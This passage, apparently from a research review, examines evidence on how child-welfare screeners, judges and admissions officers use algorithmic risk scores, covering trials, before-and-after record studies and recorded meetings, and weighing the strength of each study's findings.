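| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

The 21 percent fall in injuries amounts to about 34 fewer injury admissions per 1,000 children. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The six results are also not independent, because one visit for a serious injury can count in several rows.

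Grimon and Mills had registered the types of visit in advance but not how to combine them. When they tried four other ways, the p-values ranged from 0.045 to 0.100. The trial's randomisation also had faults. The software overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers left out, and another 80 moved from the control group to the group with scores. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the effect shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations and p rises to 0.10. The evidence that the score reduced harm is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

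Teams achieved this while investigating about 30 percent of children, with or without the score. They also did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. In both groups the investigation rate hardly varied with the score, partly because the caller's allegation and the law on it often determine whether a team investigates. Many high-scoring children also had open cases already, and in the previous year the agency had investigated 30 percent of children with a score of 20.

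Seeing a score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had seen a score (p below 0.10). No investigator visited these children after that report, so the teams had most likely become better at recognising who was safe. When the teams had seen a score, investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when the teams had not. The investigators had not received the score, so it gave them no reason to search some children more thoroughly than others.

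The difference was largest among children with a score of 20. When teams did not investigate these children, their harm index was later almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if the score had been hidden, and about 0.1 above if it had been shown (p = 0.07). Suppose 100 children have a score of 20, 10 of them are in danger, and the team can investigate 30. A team without the score might investigate 4 of the 10 in danger, and a team with it might investigate 8. Both teams investigate 30 percent of the children, so an agency that tracked only how often its staff agreed with the score would see no effect.

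This result is the best sign in the trial that the score improved attention. All 100 children have the same score, so the team cannot use it to decide which 30 to pick. Seeing the score can only lead the team to look harder at the whole group or make better use of what they already know. But the result for a single score is based on few children and could be due to chance.

Following the score more closely would probably not have helped. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened under a rule of investigating only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the rule matched the decisions of the control group's teams, Grimon and Mills used the real outcomes. Where the teams had investigated a child whom the rule would have excluded, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For children whom the rule would have added,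 they tried a range of possible benefits. Within the realistic part of that range, teams that could see the score still did slightly better than the rule, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Showing scores may also have narrowed a racial gap in decisions about low-scoring children. When scores were hidden, teams were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with such scores, but the gap was only about 2 points when scores were shown. Workers who saw a low score may have reconsidered a hasty impression, or they may have deferred to the score. However, only 170 of the children were Black, and when the researchers added hospital records of race, the estimated change fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

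### What the meeting notes can show

Grimon and Mills also looked for changes in the notes that teams typed during their discussions. They used software to sort the notes into 131 recurring topics, then tested whether a note's topics could predict if the team had seen a score. The discussions changed only slightly. Given one note from each group, predictions of which team had seen a score were right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

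Grimon and Mills searched for two lists of words to see what had changed. The first list covered family structure, with words such as "sibling", "older child" and "custody". At least one of these appeared for 59.2 percent of children without the score, and the share was 4.1 percentage points higher with it (p = 0.059). The second list covered timing, with words such as "immediate", "prior", "history", "new" and "current". The share for this list was 65.1 percent without the score and 4.3 points higher with it (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills take these changes as a sign that the score reduced the effort spent searching through the history and left more for thinking about the present allegation.

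The score may have freed effort that workers then spent on the present situation, but the word counts are weak evidence for this. The timing list combines words about the past and the present, so a note containing "long history, same concern" counts as much as one containing "new boyfriend in the home". The rise could therefore come entirely from more writing about the past.

Some of the extra words may also be about the score. The tool's screen lists a separate number for each child, so a note-taker might write "older child" just to show which number they mean. A worker explaining a high score might say that the family has a lot of prior reports. In both cases the team would be using the words because it saw a score, and it may have given the children no more thought than before.

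The choice of word lists is another weakness. In the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their plans, Grimon and Mills said they would measure attention by the time per decision and the number of characters typed (in total, in the discussion, and about child welfare history). In September 2022, before they received the notes, they added that they were especially interested in words suggesting a current injury. The paper reports the time but not the character counts, and its two word lists are not in the plan. Researchers who can choose among lists are more likely to find one that gives a significant result, which is a concern when the p-values are this close to 0.05.

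The count of characters about family history would have been a more direct test. If the score freed effort, teams should have typed less about the history and more about everything else. The score may also have come too late to save much searching. In the paper's outline of the routine, the team writes down the details of the case, then checks the score, then discusses the case. Those details normally include the family's history. If most teams had already looked up that history, the score could help them interpret it but could not save them the search.

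The time data are also inconclusive. Decisions took about a minute less with the score, out of an average of 20, but the true change could be anything from nearly three minutes less to somewhat under a minute more. The timestamps are also rough. In the subset of reports with better timestamps, only about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 20. The finding of "no significant change" therefore does not rule out a modest decrease or increase in time.

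Better evidence is that almost all the reduction in harm was in complex cases. This was true for each of the three ways Grimon and Mills identified such cases. The figures below are changes in the harm index, in standard deviations.

| Sign of a complex case | Share of children | Change in complex cases | Change in other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention something unclear or unknown | 52% | −0.096 | 0.001 |
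| Discussion of 15 minutes or more | 27% | −0.106 | −0.008 |
| Worrying hospital visit in the previous 180 days | 16% | −0.315 | −0.001 |

Freed effort would produce this pattern, but almost any useful aid would too. In a simple case the right decision is obvious without a score, so an aid can't improve it. In the control group, children with a recent hospital visit also later suffered much more harm than other children, so there was more room to reduce it.

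The first two signs are also less reliable because teams wrote the notes and held the discussions after they had seen the score or found it missing. The score did not change how many cases counted as complex, but it might have changed which ones did. The hospital visits happened before the report under discussion, so they are a safer way to divide the cases.

It is also uncertain whether the number itself mattered, because opening the tool might have reminded workers to think about the family's past, whatever the score. The control teams opened the tool too, which partly addresses this. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have a score, the team tried to see it but could not because the tool was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as badly as the control group, as we would expect if the number mattered, but there were too few of them for a reliable comparison. Grimon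 and Mills accept that seeing any score, high or low, might have made family history more prominent. They had planned to test a version that also explained the score, but the partner organisation could not accommodate it, according to a later note in the AEA RCT Registry.

The Colorado trial supports the idea that a score can free people to put more effort into other facts, but does not establish it. The teams chose better without following the score, so they must have made better use of something else, which the notes only hint at.

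### When services follow the score

Over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found that access to the screening score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for lower-risk children. Access also reduced later maltreatment referrals, and they found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

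Later referrals measure harm less directly than hospital visits. They may fall when a child moves to foster care, even if the child is no better off, because the child has left the home that prompted the first report. Services can make a child safer and still lead to more referrals, because the family meets more professionals who might report it again. In the Colorado trial, later referrals fell by only about 5 percent, well within what chance could produce, even though the hospital records showed less harm.

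The two trials tested different decisions, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether staff put more effort into cases with higher scores. The Colorado teams had to judge whether a new allegation justified an investigation, but their score left the allegation out, so it gave them only part of the information they needed. The Northampton supervisors had to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny, which is much nearer to what a risk score is for. A long history of trouble is a good reason to watch a case more closely, though it may not help much in judging whether a new phone call describes abuse.

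The Colorado teams also had less room to act on the score. An investigation is a yes-or-no decision, and limits on staff and money kept the number of investigations fairly steady, so investigating another high-scoring child would usually have meant not investigating someone else. Another visit might also have added little for a child the agency had visited a few months before. A supervisor, by contrast, may be able to add a service or a review without taking one away from another family, and a family that has been through several investigations may never have received any real help.

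This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Colorado teams could recommend services too. With the score available, they seem to have opened slightly more prevention cases for low-scoring children and slightly fewer for high-scoring ones, the opposite of what happened in Northampton. Perhaps they thought families with long histories were already receiving help.

A more basic difficulty is that services and investigations don't directly measure attention. In Colorado, attention may have followed the score even though investigations did not. If teams looked harder at the 20s and then chose better which of them to investigate, the investigation rate would stay the same, as in the example of the 100 children. The highest-scoring fifth of children also seem to have benefited most from the score, which is consistent with this explanation.

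In Northampton the opposite could have happened, with decisions following the score and attention falling. Extra placements at the top of the scale may come from supervisors rereading the file after seeing a very high score, or from supervisors deferring to the score and approving placements without opening the file. The fall in later referrals makes widespread deference less likely, since placements made without reading the file should help less often, but it does not rule it out. Checking how long the extra placements lasted would help. If supervisors were deferring, we would expect more of the children to return home within a few weeks, once a court or a caseworker had examined the facts.

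### Small effects in Douglas County

Douglas County's practice of showing the score only after a first discussion should weaken anchoring and effort saving.

Grimon and Mills report that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman nevertheless found a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. The shorter discussions are a little surprising. Teams may have stopped debating once the score agreed with them, which would do little harm. Or they may have kept the first discussion short because they knew a score was coming, in which case showing the score late did not fully prevent it from affecting their attention. The change in total time does not show which happened.

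*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the evaluation's results, along with transcripts of 207 discussions that contained only two changes of mind after a high score. With the score, workers were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and no less likely to close low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may have been especially worried about missing a child in danger. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame predicts the same imbalance, with professionals more reluctant to override a high score than a low one. Investigations did not shift this way in the Colorado trial, where the team saw the score before deliberating.

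The Douglas County trial was too small to show whether the scores made children safer, and the pandemic disrupted it. If a score raised the investigation rate from 30 to 33 percent, a trial with 1,000 reports in each group would usually miss the effect, because chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 4 points in either direction. A trial would need nearly 4,000 reports in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a change in serious injuries would take even more children, because such injuries are much rarer than investigations.

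The method of randomisation made later outcomes harder to study too. The county assigned the score to teams, so a family reported again could get a team with the score one month and a team without it the next. If each report has an even chance of going to a team with the score, a family first seen without it and reported twice more has a three in four chance of getting a team with it at least once. This does not affect comparisons of discussion time on a single report, but if a child whose family has been seen by both kinds of team goes to hospital a year later, it is unclear which group the injury belongs to. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem by keeping each family in the same group throughout.

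### One judge and two admissions scores

The trial by Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Lee and colleagues summarise the trial as finding that the score had little overall impact on decisions or on whether defendants were arrested again.

Only one judge took part in the trial, as Grimon and Mills point out, so differences between judges cannot distort the comparison. But the trial shows only how that judge responds, however many cases the judge hears. If three judges in ten follow a score closely and seven ignore it, a trial with one randomly chosen judge has a 70 percent chance of finding no effect.

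A small overall effect can also hide opposite changes that cancel out, as an average could have in the sentencing experiment by Skeem and colleagues. The Colorado trial showed that the rate can stay the same while the people counted in it change. "Little overall impact" could therefore mean that a judge ignored the score, or that the judge considered it carefully in every case and usually reached the same decision.

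Lee and colleagues compared one score with another, rather than a score with none, to test whether an applicant's chances depend on which score an admissions officer sees. Giving some applicants a deliberately worse score would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models from the same kinds of information but trained them on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate but put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the scale. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officer would see.

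This gave them a direct measure of what they call algorithmic sensitivity. If Y is 1 for an applicant who gets in and 0 for one who does not, then

algorithmic sensitivity = average of Y(higher score shown) − Y(lower score shown)

Sensitivity would be high if officers always followed the score and zero if they ignored it. The researchers found little sign of sensitivity. On average, showing officers the more favourable of the two models' scores did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed substantially.

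This result is good evidence against strong anchoring or deference in that office. The gap between the two scores was largely an accident of how the researchers had trained the models, so it gave officers no good reason to treat an applicant differently. If the score had influenced their judgement anyway, admissions should have varied with it.

The nature of the score may explain why it did not. The models predicted admission from past decisions, so a score roughly reflected how the office would have decided on similar applicants in the past. An officer who had read the essays and recommendation letters, which the models did not capture, probably learned little from the score. The university also never used it as a cut-off.

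An average over all applicants can hide an effect on those near the borderline. At a selective university, most applicants will be rejected whatever their score. Suppose 400 of 20,000 applicants are borderline, and 200 of them would be admitted with the higher score but rejected with the lower one. The higher score would then raise the average admission rate by only one percentage point.

The result also covers only admission decisions, not how closely officers read each application. The university introduced the scores partly to help officers divide their time as applications rose, and officers could use them to read promising applications earlier or flag ones that might otherwise get little notice. A higher score could have led an officer to read an application more carefully and still reject it. Because every application came with a score, the trial cannot show whether officers read less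 closely than they would have without scores.

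## Decision records before and after a score was introduced

Most agencies start showing a new score to all their staff at once, which leaves no control group. Researchers then have to estimate the score's effect from the agency's routine records of decisions. These records often cover several years, so they can show whether an effect lasted, which a short trial cannot. But researchers have to make an assumption about what would have happened without the score.

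### Three ways to infer influence

The simplest method compares decisions before and after the score's launch. Researchers often calculate the scores earlier cases would have received so they can compare cases of similar risk. If staff investigated 60 percent of the highest-scoring reports before the launch and 75 percent after it, the score may have caused the rise. Attributing the rise to the score assumes that nothing else changed how staff treated those reports during that period. A new director or news coverage of a child's death could have the same effect. A comparison group that the score could not affect helps account for such changes. If investigations also rose by ten points in that group, the score can account for only five points of the 15-point rise.

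Another method compares cases just above and just below a threshold. Suppose the software labels every report with a score of 18 or more as high risk. Families with a 17 should be much like families with an 18, so if staff investigate many more of those with an 18, the label is probably the reason. This reasoning holds only if nothing else about the cases changes abruptly at the threshold. The 2022 follow-up to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* rejects the method for Allegheny's tool because its inputs are mostly counts and yes-or-no facts. One extra fact, such as an earlier foster placement, can move a family across the threshold, and staff might react to that fact rather than the label.

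Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared decisions on either side of the boundaries between risk categories in a large county in the western United States. Staff there see a colour and a risk category on screen as well as a score from 1 to 20. At most boundaries, the researchers found no jump in decisions. Teams investigated more often when a report crossed from orange to red, but less often when it crossed from "very low" to "low", which is hard to explain if staff treat a worse category as advice to investigate. The researchers also had to include cases up to 0.10 either side of each boundary, although two boundaries were only 0.15 apart, so some cases they counted as near one boundary were nearer to another.

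The third method uses cases in which software shows some staff a wrong score. Researchers can check whether decisions follow the displayed score or the facts behind the correct one. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to anything else that influences the decisions.

### Bail in Kentucky and sentencing in Virginia

Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky compared bail decisions before and after the state made risk assessment mandatory. Judges changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more defendants, and even that increase faded as they returned to their old habits. Simulations had led reformers to hope for large and lasting falls in jail populations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that such falls have been rare, and that researchers largely attribute this to wide differences in how closely judges follow the tools.

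Those differences can open a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants, and judges in both used to release half of them without cash bail. The first county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges respond to the tool by releasing 80 percent. The second has 500 of each, and its judges release 60 percent. Across the two counties, judges now release 73 percent of white defendants and 63 percent of Black defendants, up from 50 percent of both groups.

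*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports two findings from Alex Albright's study of Kentucky bail. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. The second finding looks like selective adherence, with judges trusting a reassuring rating less for some people than for others. But some of the gap in overrides could come from facts that the rating leaves out, such as what the police officer wrote about the arrest, if those facts differed on average between Black and white defendants with the same rating.

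Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges also kept the final say. Defendants with high scores received harsher sentences than they would have without the tool, and those with low scores received more lenient ones. Young defendants tend to score high because young people reoffend more often, but judges were lenient with them anyway.

The judges who showed this leniency may have understood the score and taken it into account. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth reduces the blame. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, judges may weigh aims other than prediction, such as retribution and deterrence. But the leniency does not prove that judges studied each young defendant closely, because a judge who discounted every high score for defendants under 25 would leave the same record.

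Judges in Virginia also used the score less as time went on. Declining use can mean that staff have stopped paying attention to the score, or that they have learned from it and no longer need to look. Comparing decisions from before and after the score was introduced can help to distinguish the two, because judges who had learned from it would keep making the new kind of decision without consulting it. Kentucky's judges went back towards their earlier decisions, which suggests that they had stopped paying attention to the score.

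### Whether overrides improve decisions

A judge who overrides a score may have information that the tool didn't use, or may be wrong. It is hard to tell which from the records because they contain the outcome only for defendants whom the judge released.

Comparing judges who differ in leniency can help show how well they choose which defendants to release against a tool's recommendation. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 100 defendants, and a judge releases 50 of them, of whom 15 (30 percent) fail to appear. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judge chose well. But if a more lenient judge with a similar group of 100 releases 90, and 36 of them (40 percent) fail to appear, the first judge's choices look better than a random pick. The comparison works only if the two judges see similar defendants, as they should if the court assigns cases more or less at random.

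Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used comparisons of this kind to assess the quality of overrides in bail decisions. Only a small minority of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were about as good as random ones. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to striking facts.

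Bail tools are not especially accurate, so their accuracy does not explain why most judges did badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, which rated a defendant who would fail as riskier than one who wouldn't 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Judges can thus have real information that a tool lacks and still lose more by misusing that information than they gain from it.

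The quality of overrides also doesn't measure attention, since a judge can read every page and still make a poor decision by overreacting to one shocking detail. The result does show that an agency should not take a high override rate as a sign of careful work.

### Allegheny's flag and Allegheny's score

Allegheny County's records allow a comparison of decisions before and after a score was introduced, and a test of decisions made with wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the tool's first version. If any child's predicted risk of foster placement scored 18 or more, the software flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and closing it required a supervisor's approval. The researchers excluded reports that the law requires staff to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice about them.

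The 2022 analysis compared 12,680 reports from before the launch with 10,946 from after it, and applied the flag retrospectively to the earlier reports.

| Reports | Investigated before | Investigated after |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified for the flag | 65% | 77% |
| Did not qualify | 61% | 49% |
| All | 63% | 57% |

Screeners chose different reports to investigate once they had the tool. To check whether these choices were already changing, the researchers compared two periods before the tool existed, 2015 and the first half of 2016, and found that screeners treated reports at each score level much the same in both. The shift also appeared among screeners who had handled at least 500 cases both before and after the tool was introduced, so staff turnover cannot explain all of it.

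The flag seems to have influenced decisions more than the numerical score did. After the researchers adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, the link between the score and the decision was on average no stronger than before. But for reports that qualified for the flag, the odds of investigation rose to about three times what they would have been had they changed as they did for other reports. Further checks suggested that the score did have some influence among high-scoring reports. The researchers acknowledge that their model did not fit the data especially well.

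Investigations of other reports may have fallen because the county can investigate only a limited number of families. If a flag leads to 12 more investigations when investigators are already busy, screeners may have to close 12 other reports, even if they never look at the scores on those. The fall is therefore not good evidence that screeners deferred to low scores.

### What workers did with wrong scores

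After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores. The main fault was that live database queries sometimes returned zero instead of a count or a "yes", so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The screener saw the wrong score but could still find the correct history in the records system. The researchers later calculated the score each screener should have seen.

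Suppose 100 reports have a correct score of 12 and another 100 have a correct score of 18. One screener follows the score without checking it, and investigates 30 percent of the 12s and 60 percent of the 18s. Another studies the facts of each case and happens to investigate the same percentage at each score. As long as the scores are right, the two screeners' records look identical.

If a fault makes all 200 reports show a score of 12, the first screener investigates 30 from each group. The second screener still investigates 30 from the first group and 60 from the second, because the facts have not changed.

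An agreement rate would be misleading here. If the agency counts a 12 as a reason to close a report, the first screener agrees with the displayed score in 140 of 200 cases (70 percent) and the second in 110 (55 percent). The second screener would appear to be ignoring good advice, despite having caught the errors.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues report how the real screeners behaved.

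| Reports compared | If screeners only followed the screen | What screeners did |
|---|---|---|
| Shown a score of 11 to 15, which was either too low or not | The same share investigated | Almost 60% when it was too low, around 30% otherwise |
| Qualified for the flag but shown various scores | Fewer investigated at lower scores | About the same share at every score |
| Shown the flag, rightly or wrongly | The same share investigated | 66% overall, 57% when the flag was wrong |

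In the second comparison, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate as when they saw the flag. They also seem to have chosen well. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15 percent of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so they were not simply repeating it, but they could see the same family records as the screeners, so their view was not fully independent.

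Screeners were less reliable at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they treated these reports much like those with correct scores. The 2022 analysis also suggests that a wrong flag roughly doubled the odds of investigation compared with similar reports without one, although the estimate is so imprecise that there may be no effect. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. It could equally be that screeners spot the error but decide that getting a supervisor's approval isn't worth the trouble.

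The experienced mammogram readers in Taib's study did the opposite, dismissing false alarms but missing many cancers that the software had failed to mark. One likely reason for the difference is that the screeners had information besides the score. A caller can describe a serious danger whatever the score is, and an old foster placement is easy to recognise once someone opens the record. A faint tumour on an image is harder to notice. Screeners may also have worried more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

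*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes a study of Maryland judges by Bushway and colleagues as the closest to its own. Officials had miscalculated some of the sentencing recommendations the judges received. Judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low, but tended to discount those that were too high. They therefore let through errors that favoured the defendant, whereas the Allegheny screeners mostly caught the errors that would have closed a case.

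The test's main weakness is that the faults did not affect families at random. A faulty query that returns zero causes no error if the right answer is zero, so the fault mostly affected families with something on record. Such families may also have been the subject of more worrying calls. If so, screeners would have investigated them more often because of what the caller said, without noticing that the score was wrong.

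A screener who never looked at the scores would pass this test. The results are therefore good evidence against blind deference, but much weaker evidence that screeners compared the score with the file and found the mistake. Nobody appears to have recognised the fault from the cases it affected. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have recognised it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but they add that displaying the inputs could also have done harm by persuading workers that they no longer needed to open the original records.

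The result may not last, either. All the screeners in the early period had learned to read family records before the tool existed. Someone who joins later and has always had a score may be slower to notice when it doesn't fit the record. Most of the displayed scores were also right or very close, so the evidence on large errors comes from a minority of reports.

### Racial gaps after the Allegheny tool

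A flag that changes which families the county investigates may also change the gap between Black and white families. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 Allegheny reports where screeners had discretion, mostly about neglect, from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three researchers disclose that they helped build the tool.

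The researchers compare the gap before and after the launch. Screening could have changed in other ways too, but the method assumes that any other changes affected Black and white families equally. A separate county effort to reduce disparities, begun at the same time, would violate this assumption. The researchers know of no such change, and the gap showed no steady trend before the launch.

They had a further check for removals from home. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some reports, mainly those alleging abuse, whatever the score. These reports show how the racial gap in removals was changing where the tool could have no effect. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

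| Black–white gap | Before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations, all reports | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Investigations, after adjusting for score and other case details | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Investigations, scores of 18 to 20 | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removals within three months | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The change in removals is less certain than the others because it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators don't see the score, so the tool could have reduced that gap only by changing which families they visited.

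The 2022 analysis by De-Arteaga and her colleagues found no clear effect on disparities. The two results can be reconciled, because this earlier study ended in 2017 and had about 24,000 reports, so it could easily have missed a change of three points. Their 2020 paper had already reported a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise for white children.

The racial gap narrowed most where the software defaults to an investigation. A default can narrow the gap without screeners becoming fairer or more attentive. Suppose screeners used to investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black families and 61 percent of high-scoring white families, a gap of nine points. If the default leads them to investigate two thirds of the families whose cases they would otherwise have closed, the rates rise to 90 and 87 percent, and the gap shrinks to three points. Among 29 screeners who handled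 enough reports in both periods, the gap also varied much less from one screener to the next after the launch. A common default would produce this, but so would more consistent reading of the files.

The gap across all reports fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, while the reduction among high-scoring reports persisted. As in Kentucky, the change seems to have lasted better where it was built into the procedure than where it depended on people choosing to use the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore warn that an algorithm without a default might have different effects.

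They also looked at whether decisions had improved. Among reports involving white children, the share that screeners closed but that ended with a child in foster care within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent. Among reports involving Black children, it fell from 3.02 to 2.70 percent. Both falls came from high-scoring reports, which suggests that the flag helped screeners catch some serious cases they used to miss. This result has no comparison group, because staff never close the reports that the law requires them to investigate. As with the Colorado tools, foster care is an imperfect measure of harm because it is partly the agency's own decision.

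### A score that only morning teams could see

The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied launched its tool in December 2021. Like Douglas County's tool, it uses 460 predictors and leaves out the present allegation. Teams of up to four people screen reports in one-hour sessions, spending about 15 minutes on each report. Because of a technical limit, only the morning teams could see the score, so comparing them with the afternoon teams was close to a natural experiment.

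Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score had modest effects. Teams that could see it investigated fewer low-risk reports but did not investigate more high-risk ones. They also sent some families who might otherwise have faced a formal investigation to an informal assessment.

The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The paper describes its method as a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. But according to its discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made it impossible to tell morning and afternoon sessions apart before the launch, so the researchers could not make that comparison or know whether morning teams had always made different decisions. After the launch, the sessions did handle somewhat different reports, with more from medical staff in the afternoon and more from relatives in the morning.

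The estimates also depend on the researchers' methods. For the lowest-risk reports, the investigation rate was 5.8 percentage points lower when the score was available. After the researchers adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the details of the report, the difference was 3.7 points and no longer statistically significant. Comparisons based on whether a team used the score are even less reliable, because the supervisor leading the session could choose when to consult it. In one set of figures, teams investigated 46 percent of children when they used the score and 39 percent when they did not. In another, the investigation rate was 6.3 points lower when teams used the score.

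The effects shrank over the study period, although teams consulted the score more and more often. Staff can evidently open a score without letting it influence their decision, so an agency that counts how often they open its tool may be measuring a habit.

The fading of the effect is also harder to interpret here than in Kentucky. The researchers suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it. If they had learned from it, the effect could disappear from this comparison while the tool still influenced decisions, because the same workers sign up for different sessions. Workers who learned in the mornings to worry less about a certain kind of family might apply this in the afternoons, and the two sets of decisions would converge. Haim and Vaithianathan think that workers saw too few scores to learn this way, since each does screening duty only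 several times a month. They also mention that the tool may have become less accurate after the pandemic.

They suggest that agencies could require teams to investigate every high-risk report unless they give a reason not to. Judging by Allegheny's experience, such a rule would probably have a more lasting effect on decisions. It might not lead anyone to read the file, and in the effort models a default gives people less reason to do so.

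### The file behind a changed decision

A changed decision does not show how the screener read the file. One screener may reread the file after seeing the flag, while another may send the case on without reading it, to avoid asking a supervisor. Both decisions are recorded as "screened in", and both will appear correct if the investigator finds a child in danger.

The same problem affects the period before the tool. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny expected its screeners to review the family's records systematically, but gave them little guidance on how to use the information and could not confirm that they had looked at it. Screeners and supervisors told the researchers that they relied mainly on the child's age and the allegation. A score computed from the records would bring the family's history into the decisions of a screener who had seldom opened them, even if that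 screener still never opened the file. A colleague who had always read the records might rely on the score instead. The two screeners' decisions could shift in the same direction and by the same amount, even though one now gave more attention to the family's past and the other gave less.

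## Recorded meetings, observation and interviews

An observer sitting beside a screener can often see whether the screener opens the file, which decision records do not show. A few researchers have recorded meetings where staff discussed a score, watched staff at their desks, or asked staff how they used the scores. These studies record the reasons people give for following or rejecting a score. But they cover few sites, and most have no comparison group, so they seldom show what staff would have done without the score.

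### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

The most detailed record of such discussions comes from the trial in Douglas County, soon after the county introduced its tool. The county videotaped 52 screening meetings for Eiermann and colleagues. Eleven recordings did not save properly, and research assistants transcribed the other 41, which cover 207 reports. Only some of the teams had access to the score.

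For each report, the team looked up the parents' criminal records and the children's earlier contact with the agency, read the new report, and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score then opened it before making a final decision.

Teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, including 3.06 on the family's history, 4.51 on the report itself and 2.84 on the first discussion. The remaining time, a little under two minutes, presumably went on the score, the final decision and other conversation. The time per report ranged from 1 to 40 minutes. The few reports that took less than five minutes were clear cases, in which the family had no record and the allegation concerned only the past or fell well short of what the agency could act on.

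The teams spent about a quarter of the time reviewing the history. They did this before they opened the score, so the score could not save them that work.

### Agreeing, middling and surprising scores

When the score matched the team's view, workers said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next report. The researchers found no instance of a worker questioning such a score.

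Workers ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". Another team, unsure what to do about a complex report, saw an 8 and concluded that the case could go either way. But children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years. The screen displayed these percentages, but nobody in the transcripts discussed them. A team that read them would have seen that the tool predicted a low risk of removal, even if it learned little about the new allegation.

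Teams discussed scores most when the scores contradicted their own assessment, though most of this discussion was about the tool. Workers said the score gave too much weight to the past or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it missed the context. One team closed a neglect report with a score of 19 after a worker pointed out that the child was not malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. Another team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight.

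Eiermann and colleagues call this rationalising, which is a little harsh on some workers. The tool did leave out the current allegation, and a careful worker should compare the score with that allegation. Other explanations rested on a mistake. Several workers expected a high score when a parent had a criminal record, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

Workers raised these objections only when they disagreed with the score, which looks more like selective adherence. If a low score means little for a family with no history, it means just as little when the team already wants to close the report. It is reasonable not to argue with a score that wouldn't change the decision, but less reasonable to feel surer because of it. One worker said "you're good" if the score supports your decision.

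### Two changed decisions

The researchers found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision, and the team had planned to close both. The first, which scored 16, alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial details. After seeing the score, a worker returned to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and argued that nobody had ruled out abuse. The team re-examined the evidence because of the score, so this was not deference.

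The second report alleged sexual abuse. The team had decided to close it because the child already had another open report. After seeing a score of 20, one worker felt uncomfortable and said somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation of both reports. The worker may have reacted only to the number, but the child got more attention as a result.

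Eiermann and colleagues also used logistic regression to test whether scores predicted decisions. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), so each extra point on the score multiplied the odds by about 0.98, which is almost no relationship. However, 207 reports are too few to rule one out. Assuming the model treats investigation as the outcome, if teams investigated half the reports that scored 5, the results are consistent with their investigating anywhere from about 27 to 64 percent of those that scored 15.

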